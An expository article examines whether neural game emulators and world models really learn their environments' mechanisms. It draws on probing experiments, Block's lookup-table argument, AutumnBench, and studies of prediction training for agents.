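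Twenty people compared pairs of videos from 14 models without knowing which model had made each one. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first. PWM-WROP, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million clips from their own tasks, came third. Going by its rating, people would prefer it about 78 per cent of the time to the next-best model that directly continues a clip.

This kind of training may well help, but the study can't show by how much. The training clips and the test came from the same 150 task designs, and the researchers didn't rank the model from before this training. The rankings also measure which videos people preferred, not how often a model got the hidden object right.

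Frame comparisons were again misleading, since a model can score well by reproducing the unchanged parts of a scene. On SSIM, which measures structural similarity to the true video, Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.937 and PWM-WROP 0.917, although people ranked Gemini Omni Flash seventh and PWM-WROP third.

*WMEval* runs the same actions in an emulator and in the game engine Unity, using the Unity run as the reference. In a billiards scene, Project Genie's score for preserving a character's identity fell from 76 per cent after small camera movements to 30 per cent after a full turn, while LingBot-World's rose from 67 to 88 per cent.

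In another test scene, a rolling ball should knock over an object, and others should then fall in turn. An AI judge found the complete chain in 13 of 15 videos from Unity but only 3 of 15 from Project Genie. Unity's simulation is the reference, so its two failures are probably the judge's mistakes, but they are too few to explain the gap. When the judge answered questions about single stages, its accuracy was 90 per cent for Project Genie and 100 per cent for Unity. As with the taxi routes, the model looked much better when checked one step at a time than when checked on the whole sequence.

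## Does a matching emulator contain the game's mechanism?

The tests so far examine only the emulator's inputs and outputs. A researcher with access to the network can also look inside it for the game's mechanism. "Mechanism" can mean the program's instructions, the variables the program keeps (such as the ball's position and the score), or the rules that relate those variables (such as "the ball turns back when it reaches a wall").

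A neural emulator has no counterpart of the game's instructions. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes how an Atari 2600's processor reads these instructions one at a time from the cartridge. The console has no stored picture to send to the screen, so the processor has to update the graphics chip as the television's beam draws each line. A neural emulator computes every frame with the same long series of multiplications and additions.

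A copy of a game can keep its rules without its original instructions. Maier and colleagues wrote two new versions of the console that run the original cartridges, and both matched an established emulator's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games they tested. They contrast these with JAXAtari, which can't run cartridges. Its developers rewrote each game's logic in new code. Nobody writes the rules into a neural emulator, so any counterpart of the game's variables or rules has to come from training.

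Even an exact match guarantees little about what that counterpart looks like. In the bouncing-ball game, machine B's phase corresponds to machine A's cell and direction, and every exact match allows some translation of this kind. But the translation may be too complicated for anyone to find, and it needn't cover variables that never affect the screen. A neural emulator matches the game only approximately, so it may not allow such a translation at all.

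There is still good reason to expect a matching emulator to contain some counterpart of the game's variables. In Breakout, the ball's path between collisions depends on its position and direction, not on the score or which bricks remain. A network that computes these two quantities can predict the ball's path for combinations of score and bricks absent from its training data.

### Reading the ball's position from the network

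In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) looked for such counterparts in two emulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into a 4-by-4 grid of symbols, called tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND removes noise from an image using a network that narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again. Side connections carry detail past the bottleneck.

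Zhang recorded the activity of each network's layers on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. A linear probe then estimated each quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer. Zhang scored the estimates on frames that the probe had not trained on, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Zhang also tried nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. The table shows the results for Breakout, using the best layer for each quantity.

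| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and score are weak evidence of what the networks learned, because a probe can read both from the raw pixels just as well. The ball result is stronger evidence, since the pixel probe fails to find the ball. But a 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe learned from only 8,000 frames, so the pixel probe may have failed because it fitted accidental patterns.

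An $R^2$ of 0.85 also leaves a fairly large error, typically 0.39 standard deviations of the ball's position. If the ball spent equal time at every point across a 160-pixel screen, the error would be about 18 pixels. Linear probes for the ball did better in Pong, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects.

Most of what the probe could read in IRIS was available before the model predicted anything. The probe scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in the part that compresses the image, and only slightly higher, 0.85, in the transformer. In DIAMOND, the linear probe scored highest at the bottleneck. In one later layer it scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. That layer still contained the ball's position, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract, so a low linear score doesn't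 show that a variable is missing.

Zhang probed only quantities that are visible in a single frame, and did not probe the ball's direction, which an emulator has to infer from several frames.

An emulator can also contain a variable that probes can read and still update it wrongly. Probes read the score almost perfectly from IRIS. But Alonso and colleagues found that a separately trained copy generated Breakout frames in which the score and bricks were inconsistent from one frame to the next.

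### Changing the variable

Suppose machine B had a spare memory cell that recorded the ball's direction but did not affect the next phase. A probe would read the direction perfectly, yet erasing the cell would change nothing on the screen. To find out whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the variable's value inside the network and check whether the prediction changes to match.

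Zhang tried this in the fifth layer of IRIS, on Breakout, by adding a shift to the hidden numbers $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the direction given by the probe's weights, so a larger $\alpha$ produces a higher reading. Larger shifts also changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the paddle and for both of the ball's coordinates. With the largest shift reported, the change was about 16 times as large for the paddle as for the ball.

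The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears for Zhang's conclusion that the network uses these variables. Zhang measures the size of the change by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small disturbance in almost any direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. Evenly spaced numbers from zero upwards have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares, so a random direction could have given the same result. Zhang reports no test with random directions and no check that the predicted ball moved to where the new reading implied.

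Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, the parts of the transformer that determine which tokens contribute to a prediction. Each head drew on the equivalent of about three to six of the 17 tokens, and the most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen. These measurements show where each head's information comes from, but not what the network does with it.

In a removal test, Zhang replaced each token in turn with zeros, an average or a random symbol. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. In Breakout, the most important token covered part of the score and bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The effect of replacing a token had a correlation of 0.56 with its distance from the ball, which, read literally, means that tokens farther from the ball tended to matter more. The test shows that IRIS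 depends on some regions more than others, but it provides little evidence that IRIS tracks the ball.

Liu and Chen (2026) set a much stricter test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network with 192 hidden numbers to predict two colliding discs from noisy measurements of their positions and velocities. Some training examples showed what would happen if one disc's velocity suddenly changed. To make such a change inside the network, they altered its hidden numbers once, using a combination of just four directions, then let it predict 12 further steps without new measurements.

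The simulator provided the correct path for the altered disc, so Liu and Chen could check whether the predictions followed it. They also compared each edit with random edits and with edits meant for a different target. Edits to velocity passed, and the method worked in at least two of three newly trained copies, as Liu and Chen had required in advance. Edits to position failed the comparisons designed to show that an edit has a specific effect.

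The velocity result is better evidence than Zhang's shifts because the researchers specified the correct outcome in advance and the network had to maintain it. Even so, the four directions aren't a complete copy of the discs' state. The effect of an edit quickly spread to the rest of the hidden numbers, and training had included similar changes.

### A definition based on what is inside

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "world model" for a representation inside a network, and their formal definition includes reading and changing variables. By that definition, a learned simulator such as Ha and Schmidhuber's doesn't necessarily contain a world model.

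For Breakout, let $w$ be the console's complete state and $\alpha(w)$ the frames the network receives. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns those frames into hidden numbers $z$, and the rest, $f_2$, turns $z$ into the predicted frame. The network contains a model of the ball's position if

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The function $\varphi$ finds the ball's position in the console's state, and $g$ reads it from the network. The equation requires the two readings to agree, at least approximately. Both functions must be simple, because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the ball's position by itself. For example, $g$ could be a linear probe.

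Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute the same quantity from the network's input. In Zhang's results, the paddle and score fail this condition, while the ball passes if one accepts the comparison with raw pixels. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute the quantity from the output. This condition is awkward for a visible game object, because the emulator's task is to produce a picture that shows it.

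The ball's direction seems a better candidate because a single frame doesn't show it, but an emulator that receives several frames at once may still have it in its input. Li and colleagues warn that a series of partial observations often contains the full state already. They cite Floris Takens's theorem that, for a smooth deterministic system whose state has $n$ dimensions, $2n + 1$ successive readings of one suitable measurement are generally enough to reconstruct the state. A researcher who finds the ball's direction inside the network should therefore check whether an equally simple probe could read it from the input frames.

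A world model is *causal* if its value determines some feature of the output:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

Here $h$ could find the ball in the predicted frame, and $\varphi_2$ would calculate that location from the probe's reading. Li and colleagues recommend also checking whether the equation holds after the hidden numbers are altered. Their example is a network that predicted the text of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron indicated whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

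The definition covers only how a network represents the current state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work, so an emulator could meet all their conditions and still respond wrongly to the joystick.

### Perfect predictions without a model

Li and colleagues do not assume that a network with perfect accuracy has a world model. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. By the behavioural standard, though, the table matches tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a player would lose nothing by using it.

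No lookup table could cover Atari games, because they have far too many possible action sequences. An emulator that correctly predicts the results of new sequences must have learned some regularities, but these may not be the game's rules. Li and colleagues note that networks trained on Othello moves contain a representation of the board and also use unreliable shortcuts.

Behavioural tests are the right way to decide whether an emulator can replace a game. They work even when nobody can inspect the system's internals, and they don't require guessing which variables matter. Examining the internals is more useful for judging how the emulator will behave in untested situations. If changing its internal representation of the ball's position reliably moves the predicted ball, whatever else is on the screen, that is some reason to expect the emulator to cope with a new arrangement of bricks.

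A readable state is weak evidence of good performance on its own. Vafa and colleagues could read a taxi's location from networks that failed after small detours. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* provides a more direct comparison, using PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports the results of planning with several versions of one world model:

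| Version | Probe's $R^2$ for the state | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 92.7% |

A fifth version, with an $R^2$ of −6.14, completed only 2 per cent of tasks. The probe detected a representation that had broken down completely, but it couldn't distinguish a mediocre model from a very good one.

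### Does a long match need a copy of the state?

In a maze experiment by Xia and colleagues, an emulator stayed accurate with true coordinates but not with a learned image code. This seems to suggest that a matching emulator does contain the game's mechanism.

Xia and colleagues attribute the errors to how the image code was arranged. Training a code to reproduce pictures tends to give similar pictures similar codes, so two walls of the same colour can have nearly the same code even at opposite ends of the maze.

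They tried to correct this without giving the network any coordinates. The new encoder combines several recent frames into each code, and two extra penalties in training control how far apart the codes are. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are two codes, after a simple transformation that gives them all the same length, the penalties are

$$L_{slow} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert, \qquad L_{uniform} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2}$$

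where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over pairs. The first penalty uses pairs from the same short recording and pulls them together, because a player can't move far in a few steps. Alone, it would reward a network that gave every frame the same code. The second uses pairs from different recordings and pushes them apart.

Xia and colleagues then trained a nonlinear probe to read the player's position and heading from each kind of code. The table shows the probe's average squared error.

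| Environment | Standard code | Reshaped code |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 maze | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 9-by-9 maze | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| Minecraft | 0.137 | 0.081 |

The reshaped code also reduced the rollout error in all three environments, with each of the three prediction networks tested. In a 10,000-step rollout of the larger maze, the emulator kept moving through different areas instead of getting stuck at one wall. But it was still much less accurate than the emulator that used true coordinates.

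The experiment does not isolate the effect of the code's arrangement. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that coordinates specify where the player is in the whole maze, while an image shows only the surroundings. The emulator with coordinates therefore had more information, as well as better-arranged information. The reshaped code also drew on several frames, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information in them.

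An emulator that matches the game exactly only has to distinguish situations with different futures, and it needn't use coordinates. *Compact but Moving* (2026) points out that a short code doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the information needed to distinguish them. Xia and colleagues show that a network learns long predictions more easily when the code follows the layout of the maze, but this doesn't establish that an exact match requires such a code. A further test would be to replace the code for one location with the code for another and see whether the rollout continues from the new place.

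### Emulators written as programs

An emulator can also be an explicit program, which makes its variables and rules much easier to inspect. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write many small programs, each describing part of a game's behaviour, and combined the programs' predictions by multiplying their weighted probabilities. Agents used the resulting models to plan in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, including in levels that were not used to build them.

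*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Valentin Six, Frederik Panse and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares such programs with the true environment in every possible situation. Its method, Pinductor, gives a language model a description of the task, a list of the state's variables and a few recorded games showing only what a player could observe. The language model then writes a program for the environment. Pinductor checks how well the program explains the recordings, using a particle filter like the one in Andrecki and Taylor's experiment, and has the language model correct the errors.

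In one environment, called Block, a gripper has to stack six blocks in order. The player sees only the column under the gripper and any block it is holding. Block has 105,840 reachable states and four actions, so the researchers could compare all 423,360 combinations.

The program was exactly right in 19 of the 30 test games. In those games, the agent earned an average reward of 0.257, almost the same as the 0.259 it would have earned with the true rules. In the other 11 games, it earned nothing.

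All 11 faulty programs contained the same mistake. When the player tries to move a gripper past the end of the row, it reappears at the other end, whereas in the real environment it stays where it is. The 780 recorded steps never included such a move, so both rules fitted the recordings equally well. Most of the programs had the correct rule before the agent started playing, but that may only reflect the language model's bias toward that rule. In three of the ten runs, later corrections replaced the correct rule with the wrong one.

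A wrong rule can also be harmless. In the game Lava, stepping into lava ends the game with no reward, but half of the runs produced a program in which the player couldn't enter the lava. An agent heading for the goal avoids lava under either rule. The average reward was 0.457 with the inexact programs and 0.514 with the exact ones. A judge who walked into the lava would tell the two kinds of program apart at once.

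These programs show that a learned emulator can recover all of a small environment's rules. But Six and colleagues supplied the list of variables, which a network trained on screens has to discover. Even with that help, none of the 149 programs the method produced for MineSweeper was exact.

### Looking for the mechanism in a real chip

When researchers fail to find a game's rules inside a neural emulator, the rules may be absent or the methods may be inadequate. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience techniques on a system that certainly has a mechanism, a simulation of the Atari's processor as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire.

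They first removed transistors one at a time, much as Zhang later replaced tokens. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing certain other transistors stopped only one game. Each transistor is part of a simple function, such as adding two numbers, that different games use in different ways, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this result that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

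Analyzing the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. One closely followed the processor's clock, and another the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the mechanism, but finding them did not explain how the processor works. A satisfactory explanation would describe how it fetches an instruction, decodes it, changes the contents of its registers and stores the result.

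The experiment is stronger evidence that computations are hard to explain than that variables are hard to find. Jonas and Kording studied the processor while the games were starting and nobody was playing. An Atari stores a ball's position in a separate memory chip, where anyone who knows the right byte can read it. Still, the processor was running the games' actual instructions, and the methods did not recover how it carried them out. Failing to find a mechanism in a neural emulator with similar methods would therefore be poor evidence that it has none.

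Maier and colleagues built their new versions of the Atari partly to make such tests possible with newer methods. They rewrote operations such as reading memory so that a researcher can calculate how a small change in a byte would affect a pixel, without changing the console's output. They demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen. Researchers could use the same system to check an explanation method against a known answer before applying it to a neural emulator.

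## When accurate prediction counts as evidence of understanding

Andrecki and Taylor hold that one can test an agent's understanding of its environment by how accurately it predicts observations. They don't spell out the reasoning, but it probably runs something like this:

1. A network receives frames and actions, but never the game's rules.
2. It then predicts frames correctly in situations that were not in its training data.
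3. It could do this only by learning how the game works.
4. Learning how the game works is the same as understanding it.
5. So accurate prediction shows that the network understands the game.

Step 3 is a factual claim, and it is false if a network can pass the test some other way. Step 4 is about what a word means, and some researchers reject it even when predictions are perfect.

### How much a passed test is worth

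A passed test is evidence of understanding to the extent that a system without understanding would have failed it. Write $U$ for "the system understands" and $\bar{U}$ for "it does not". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(\bar{U} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\bar{U})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid U)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \bar{U})}$$

The left side is the odds of understanding after the test, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, and if it is 1, passing the test leaves the odds unchanged.

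Suppose $U$ means that a network has learned the rules of Pong well enough to apply them in situations missing from its training recordings, and that a judge initially gives $U$ a probability of 20 per cent. The judge can either measure next-frame accuracy on games like those in the training data or run a 500-step rollout with actions that the recorded player would never have chosen. The numbers in the table are invented.

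| Test | Pass rate with the rules | Pass rate without them | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of $U$ after a pass | Probability of $U$ after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame, familiar play | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 22% | 2% |
| Long rollout, unfamiliar actions | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% | 9% |

Passing the easy test is weak evidence that a network understands the environment, because nearly every network passes. Failing it is much more informative. Passing the long rollout is strong evidence of understanding, but a failure there is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because small errors can build up even in a network that has learned the right rules.

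Repeating the easy test adds almost no evidence, because a network that has only learned one player's habits will probably pass every time. Ten passes would multiply the odds by about 2.6 only if the results were independent.

The hardest number to estimate is how often a network that doesn't understand the game would still pass, because such a network could make its predictions in many ways. It might copy the last frame, memorise recordings or rely on patterns in one player's behaviour. Baselines help with this estimate. In Maheshwari's test, for example, V-JEPA 2 did almost as well with its predictor switched off, so its score was weak evidence that it had predicted anything.

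The ratio also depends on what the judge knows about the method. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board. A spectator who didn't know this would reasonably take the games as evidence of skill, because few people who can't play chess could produce such moves. For someone who knows the trick, the likelihood ratio is 1, since the man would have made the same moves whether or not he could play.

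### The lookup-table objection

Block's main example is a machine that converses by searching a list. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

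He extends the argument to vision by imagining creatures whose eyes deliver a series of black and white dots. The number of such pictures is finite, so programmers could list every possible sequence and a response to each. An Atari emulator could likewise be a table that lists every sequence of joystick actions beside the frames it produces, and it would match the game perfectly up to some number of steps.

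For 100 steps of Pong from one starting state, with six actions available at each step, a lookup table with one row per action sequence needs $6^{100}$ rows, or about $6.5 \times 10^{77}$. If only three of the actions had different effects, it would still need about $5 \times 10^{47}$. A network with a billion 32-bit weights stores $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ bits, far less than one bit per row, so no real network could store the table row by row.

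Block considered the objection that such a table is too large to build. He estimated that his own machine would need about $10^{1500}$ conversations, but answered that it only has to be logically possible. That answer is fair against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition. It matters much less to a judge weighing evidence about an actual emulator, who can give the table a probability of zero. The likelihood ratio then depends on the other ways a network might pass without understanding.

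Ruling out a table of whole histories establishes that the network compresses. If it predicts the results of many new action sequences, it must use the same calculations for a great many of them. A lookup table can also compress. Machine B in the bouncing-ball game looks up which cell to display in a table that has only six entries and works for games of any length. A table of whole histories needs six times as many rows for each additional step of Pong.

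But the size of the table doesn't show that the network has compressed the data into the right rules. Suppose every recorded game of Pong came from a player who never missed. A network could learn that the ball always bounces back at the player's edge of the screen, wherever the paddle is. This rule is simpler than the real one and fits every recording, but it fails the first time a player misses. The taxi-route networks that failed after small detours had also compressed their training data, but not into a correct map.

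Block suggests a more practical version of his machine, which combines a small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. That program, about 200 lines long, found keywords such as "father" in what people typed and returned stock replies. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely fooled for long those who set out to explore its limits. A neural emulator that lacks understanding would realistically also rely on a mixture of memory and shortcuts, and testing it on an unfamiliar rollout is a good way to expose this.

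Anyone who replies by appealing to the size of the table is no longer judging by behaviour alone. Block points out that requiring a system to avoid an exponentially growing search already sets a condition on its internal processing. A judge who sees only the screen doesn't know how much memory the emulator has.

He also doubts that compression is enough for intelligence. He imagines a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations at each step, so it needs no enormous table, but he thinks it still isn't intelligent. He offers this as an opinion, and many people would disagree. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to his paper, also objects to the original example, arguing that the conversation machine's fault is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

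### Why a domino never falls

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a system can track every state of a process without understanding it. One of their examples, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer that tests whether a number is prime, built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall. To test 641, somebody places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. The falling dominoes carry signals through loops that check for divisors. If a loop finds one, a row called the divisor stretch falls; otherwise, a different row, the prime stretch, does.

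Suppose someone asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A model that tracks each domino can correctly answer that its neighbours never fall, but the same question then applies to the neighbours, and so on back along the chain. The useful answer is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that simulating the dominoes, however accurately, does not amount to understanding what the computer does.

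The broken screen on level 256 of Pac-Man is a similar case. An emulator trained on recordings of that level might draw the garbled graphics correctly. A person who understands the fault knows that a one-byte counter has overflowed, and can work out what would happen if the counter had two bytes.

One could reply that "641 is prime" is itself a state that a good world model would represent. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can contain any abstract idea, defenders of the theory can explain every failure by adding another state. The theory then becomes impossible to refute and amounts to saying that a world model understands once somebody has put the understanding into it.

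They don't deny that AI can understand, and they decline to define understanding. They argue against the view that a network understands because it contains representations of states and rules, so they set aside video generators and game emulators. But if tracking the dominoes correctly isn't enough for a network to understand the computer, there is even less reason to think a network understands it when it only produces correct pictures of the dominoes.

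### Understanding as a set of abilities

Someone who defines understanding by a system's abilities can reasonably reply that a person who knows that the dominoes test for primes can predict results without simulating every step. Since 649 is 11 × 59, this person can say at once that the divisor stretch will fall. They can also predict that without the loop that checks for 11, the computer would wrongly report that 121 is prime. A step-by-step simulator could reach both answers, but only by running each case from the beginning.

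On this view, the concept of a prime gives the system new abilities that a judge can test, so it isn't an arbitrary addition to the model. Gupta and Pruthi themselves rely on abilities when they argue that checking each step of a mathematical proof is not enough to understand it. They use a list from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, which includes picking out a proof's key steps, explaining why a step is natural and outlining the whole. Their examples may therefore show that predicting the next state is too narrow a test, not that behaviour can't reveal understanding.

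The domino example limits what an emulator can show by itself. Its only output is the next frame, so it can't explain why a domino stays up. A defender of the ability view would have to say that the emulator understands how the dominoes move but not what they calculate.

Block's table also remains a problem for this view as a definition of understanding, because programmers could in principle add good answers to questions about primes. But asking more kinds of question is a good way to gather evidence. A shortcut that predicts the next frame is unlikely to also give correct answers about altered rules or distant goals, so passing several different tests raises the likelihood ratio more than passing the same test several times.

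### AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), they introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, including simple versions of arcade games and simulations of plant growth. A person or an AI model first explores a world freely, with no score, and can reset it at any time. A test follows, and there are three for each world, or 129 in all:

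- In masked-frame prediction, the player sees a recorded sequence with parts of the later frames hidden, and chooses from six options what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame.
- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to say when.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models. The people scored 90.2 per cent, and the best of those models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, scored 39.9 per cent. Its scores by task were 44.2 per cent on masked frames (guessing gives about 17), 19.8 per cent on change detection and 55.8 per cent on planning. Stronger models have come out since.

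Warrier and colleagues set the human score on each problem at the 80th percentile of about 20 participants' scores, because some participants seemed to make little effort. On a problem marked right or wrong, the human score is therefore full marks if about five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had only one attempt. The typical participant's lead over the models is therefore probably smaller than the published scores suggest.

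People and models also explored differently. Resetting and waiting without acting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for each of the original five models. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check a result. The researchers think this helped people work out the rules, but they haven't tested whether it caused the higher scores.

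### What a perfect predictor could answer

Warrier and colleagues also showed how a system that predicts the next state could attempt each task. For masked frames, it would run many rollouts, keep those that match the visible parts and choose the option that appears most often at the end. For change detection, it would report the first frame that is very unlikely given its predictions. For planning, it would search possible actions for a route to the goal.

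They then built an agent that had each world's actual program, so no agent could predict better. It still scored below the human figure on all three tasks. They describe its scores on masked frames and change detection as upper limits for any next-state predictor. They exclude its planning scores because a learned policy might do better than its search method.

"Upper limit" seems too strong. In change detection, the correct answer is the first moment at which the original rules make the observations impossible. A perfect predictor could find that moment without error by waiting for an observation that has zero probability under those rules. The agent instead compared the original and altered programs under the same random actions. In a world that involves chance, two runs can differ even under the same rules. Random actions may also never trigger the change, and in two of the worlds they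 didn't within 1,000 steps.

A perfect next-state predictor therefore contains the information needed for all three tasks, but an agent must also choose which actions to try and draw conclusions from the results. The agent's low scores probably reflect a lack of these skills, along with the generous way people were scored.

### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

If accurate prediction brings understanding, training an agent to predict should help it act. Several research groups now train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after each action, and report that the agents then complete more tasks. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026), Che, Yan and colleagues checked whether better prediction explained the improvement.

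The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, in ALFWorld, a simulated house described in text. A typical task is to heat an apple and put it in the bin. One copy of the model received rewards for predictions that resembled the true next observation. For another copy, the researchers replaced each true observation with a real observation from a different moment, so it learned to predict the wrong thing. A third copy received random rewards. The table shows the results as percentages. In the first three columns of results, the agent chose from a list of allowed actions.

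| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75 | 11.48 | 56.20 | 0.02 |
| True observations | 57.00 | 37.30 | 83.94 | 8.95 |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25 | 34.55 | 83.21 | 14.52 |
| Random rewards | 52.75 | 30.41 | 87.23 | 14.34 |

Training on true observations more than tripled the success rate, but this is weaker evidence that prediction helps than it appears. Training on mismatched observations produced 89 per cent of the same gain, although it made the model's predictions much worse, and random rewards produced 73 per cent. True observations added only 2.75 percentage points over mismatched ones in single attempts and made almost no difference over 64 attempts. Without the list of actions, the agent trained on true observations did worse than both controls.

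Training seems to have helped mainly by changing how the agents behaved. The untrained agent spent about 25 per cent of its steps repeating a cycle of actions and observations, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the trained agents. The trained agents also considered more alternatives before acting, and far fewer of their actions failed.

In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the gap in prediction was even wider. The model trained on true observations predicted correctly 71.67 per cent of the time and the mismatched one 10.08 per cent, but their success rates were 1.65 and 1.14 per cent.

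An agent's improvement after prediction training is weak evidence that it has learned how its environment works, because an agent trained on mismatched observations improved almost as much. These results don't show that prediction is useless for acting, because the researchers compared true and mismatched observations in only one small model, on text tasks, and its training did not include searching through predicted futures, as a planner would. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), which Che and colleagues cite, found that models with a more accurate internal record of a Rubik's cube gained more from later training.

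### From capable agents back to models

Success at many different goals can be much stronger evidence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach enough goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They make several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes the full state.
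- The rules, including any probabilities, never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts a goal as an instruction and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal made up of at most $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, it succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

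$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices between two goals. Suppose that pressing "up" moves a paddle with probability 0.75, as it might with sticky actions. In both goals, the agent presses "up" from the same state 100 times, returning there between presses. One goal requires the paddle to move at most $k$ times, and the other requires it to move more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If $k$ is 60, a good agent chooses "more than 60", and if $k$ is 90, it chooses "at most 90". It switches at a value of $k$ close to 75, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of the probability.

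If the agent can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate for this paddle is off by at most about 0.065. With 10,001 sub-goals, the maximum error is about 0.0065. In a deterministic environment, $P$ is always 0 or 1, so the maximum error is zero.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

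The result doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal it has to reach in the next step without its choices revealing anything useful about the probabilities.

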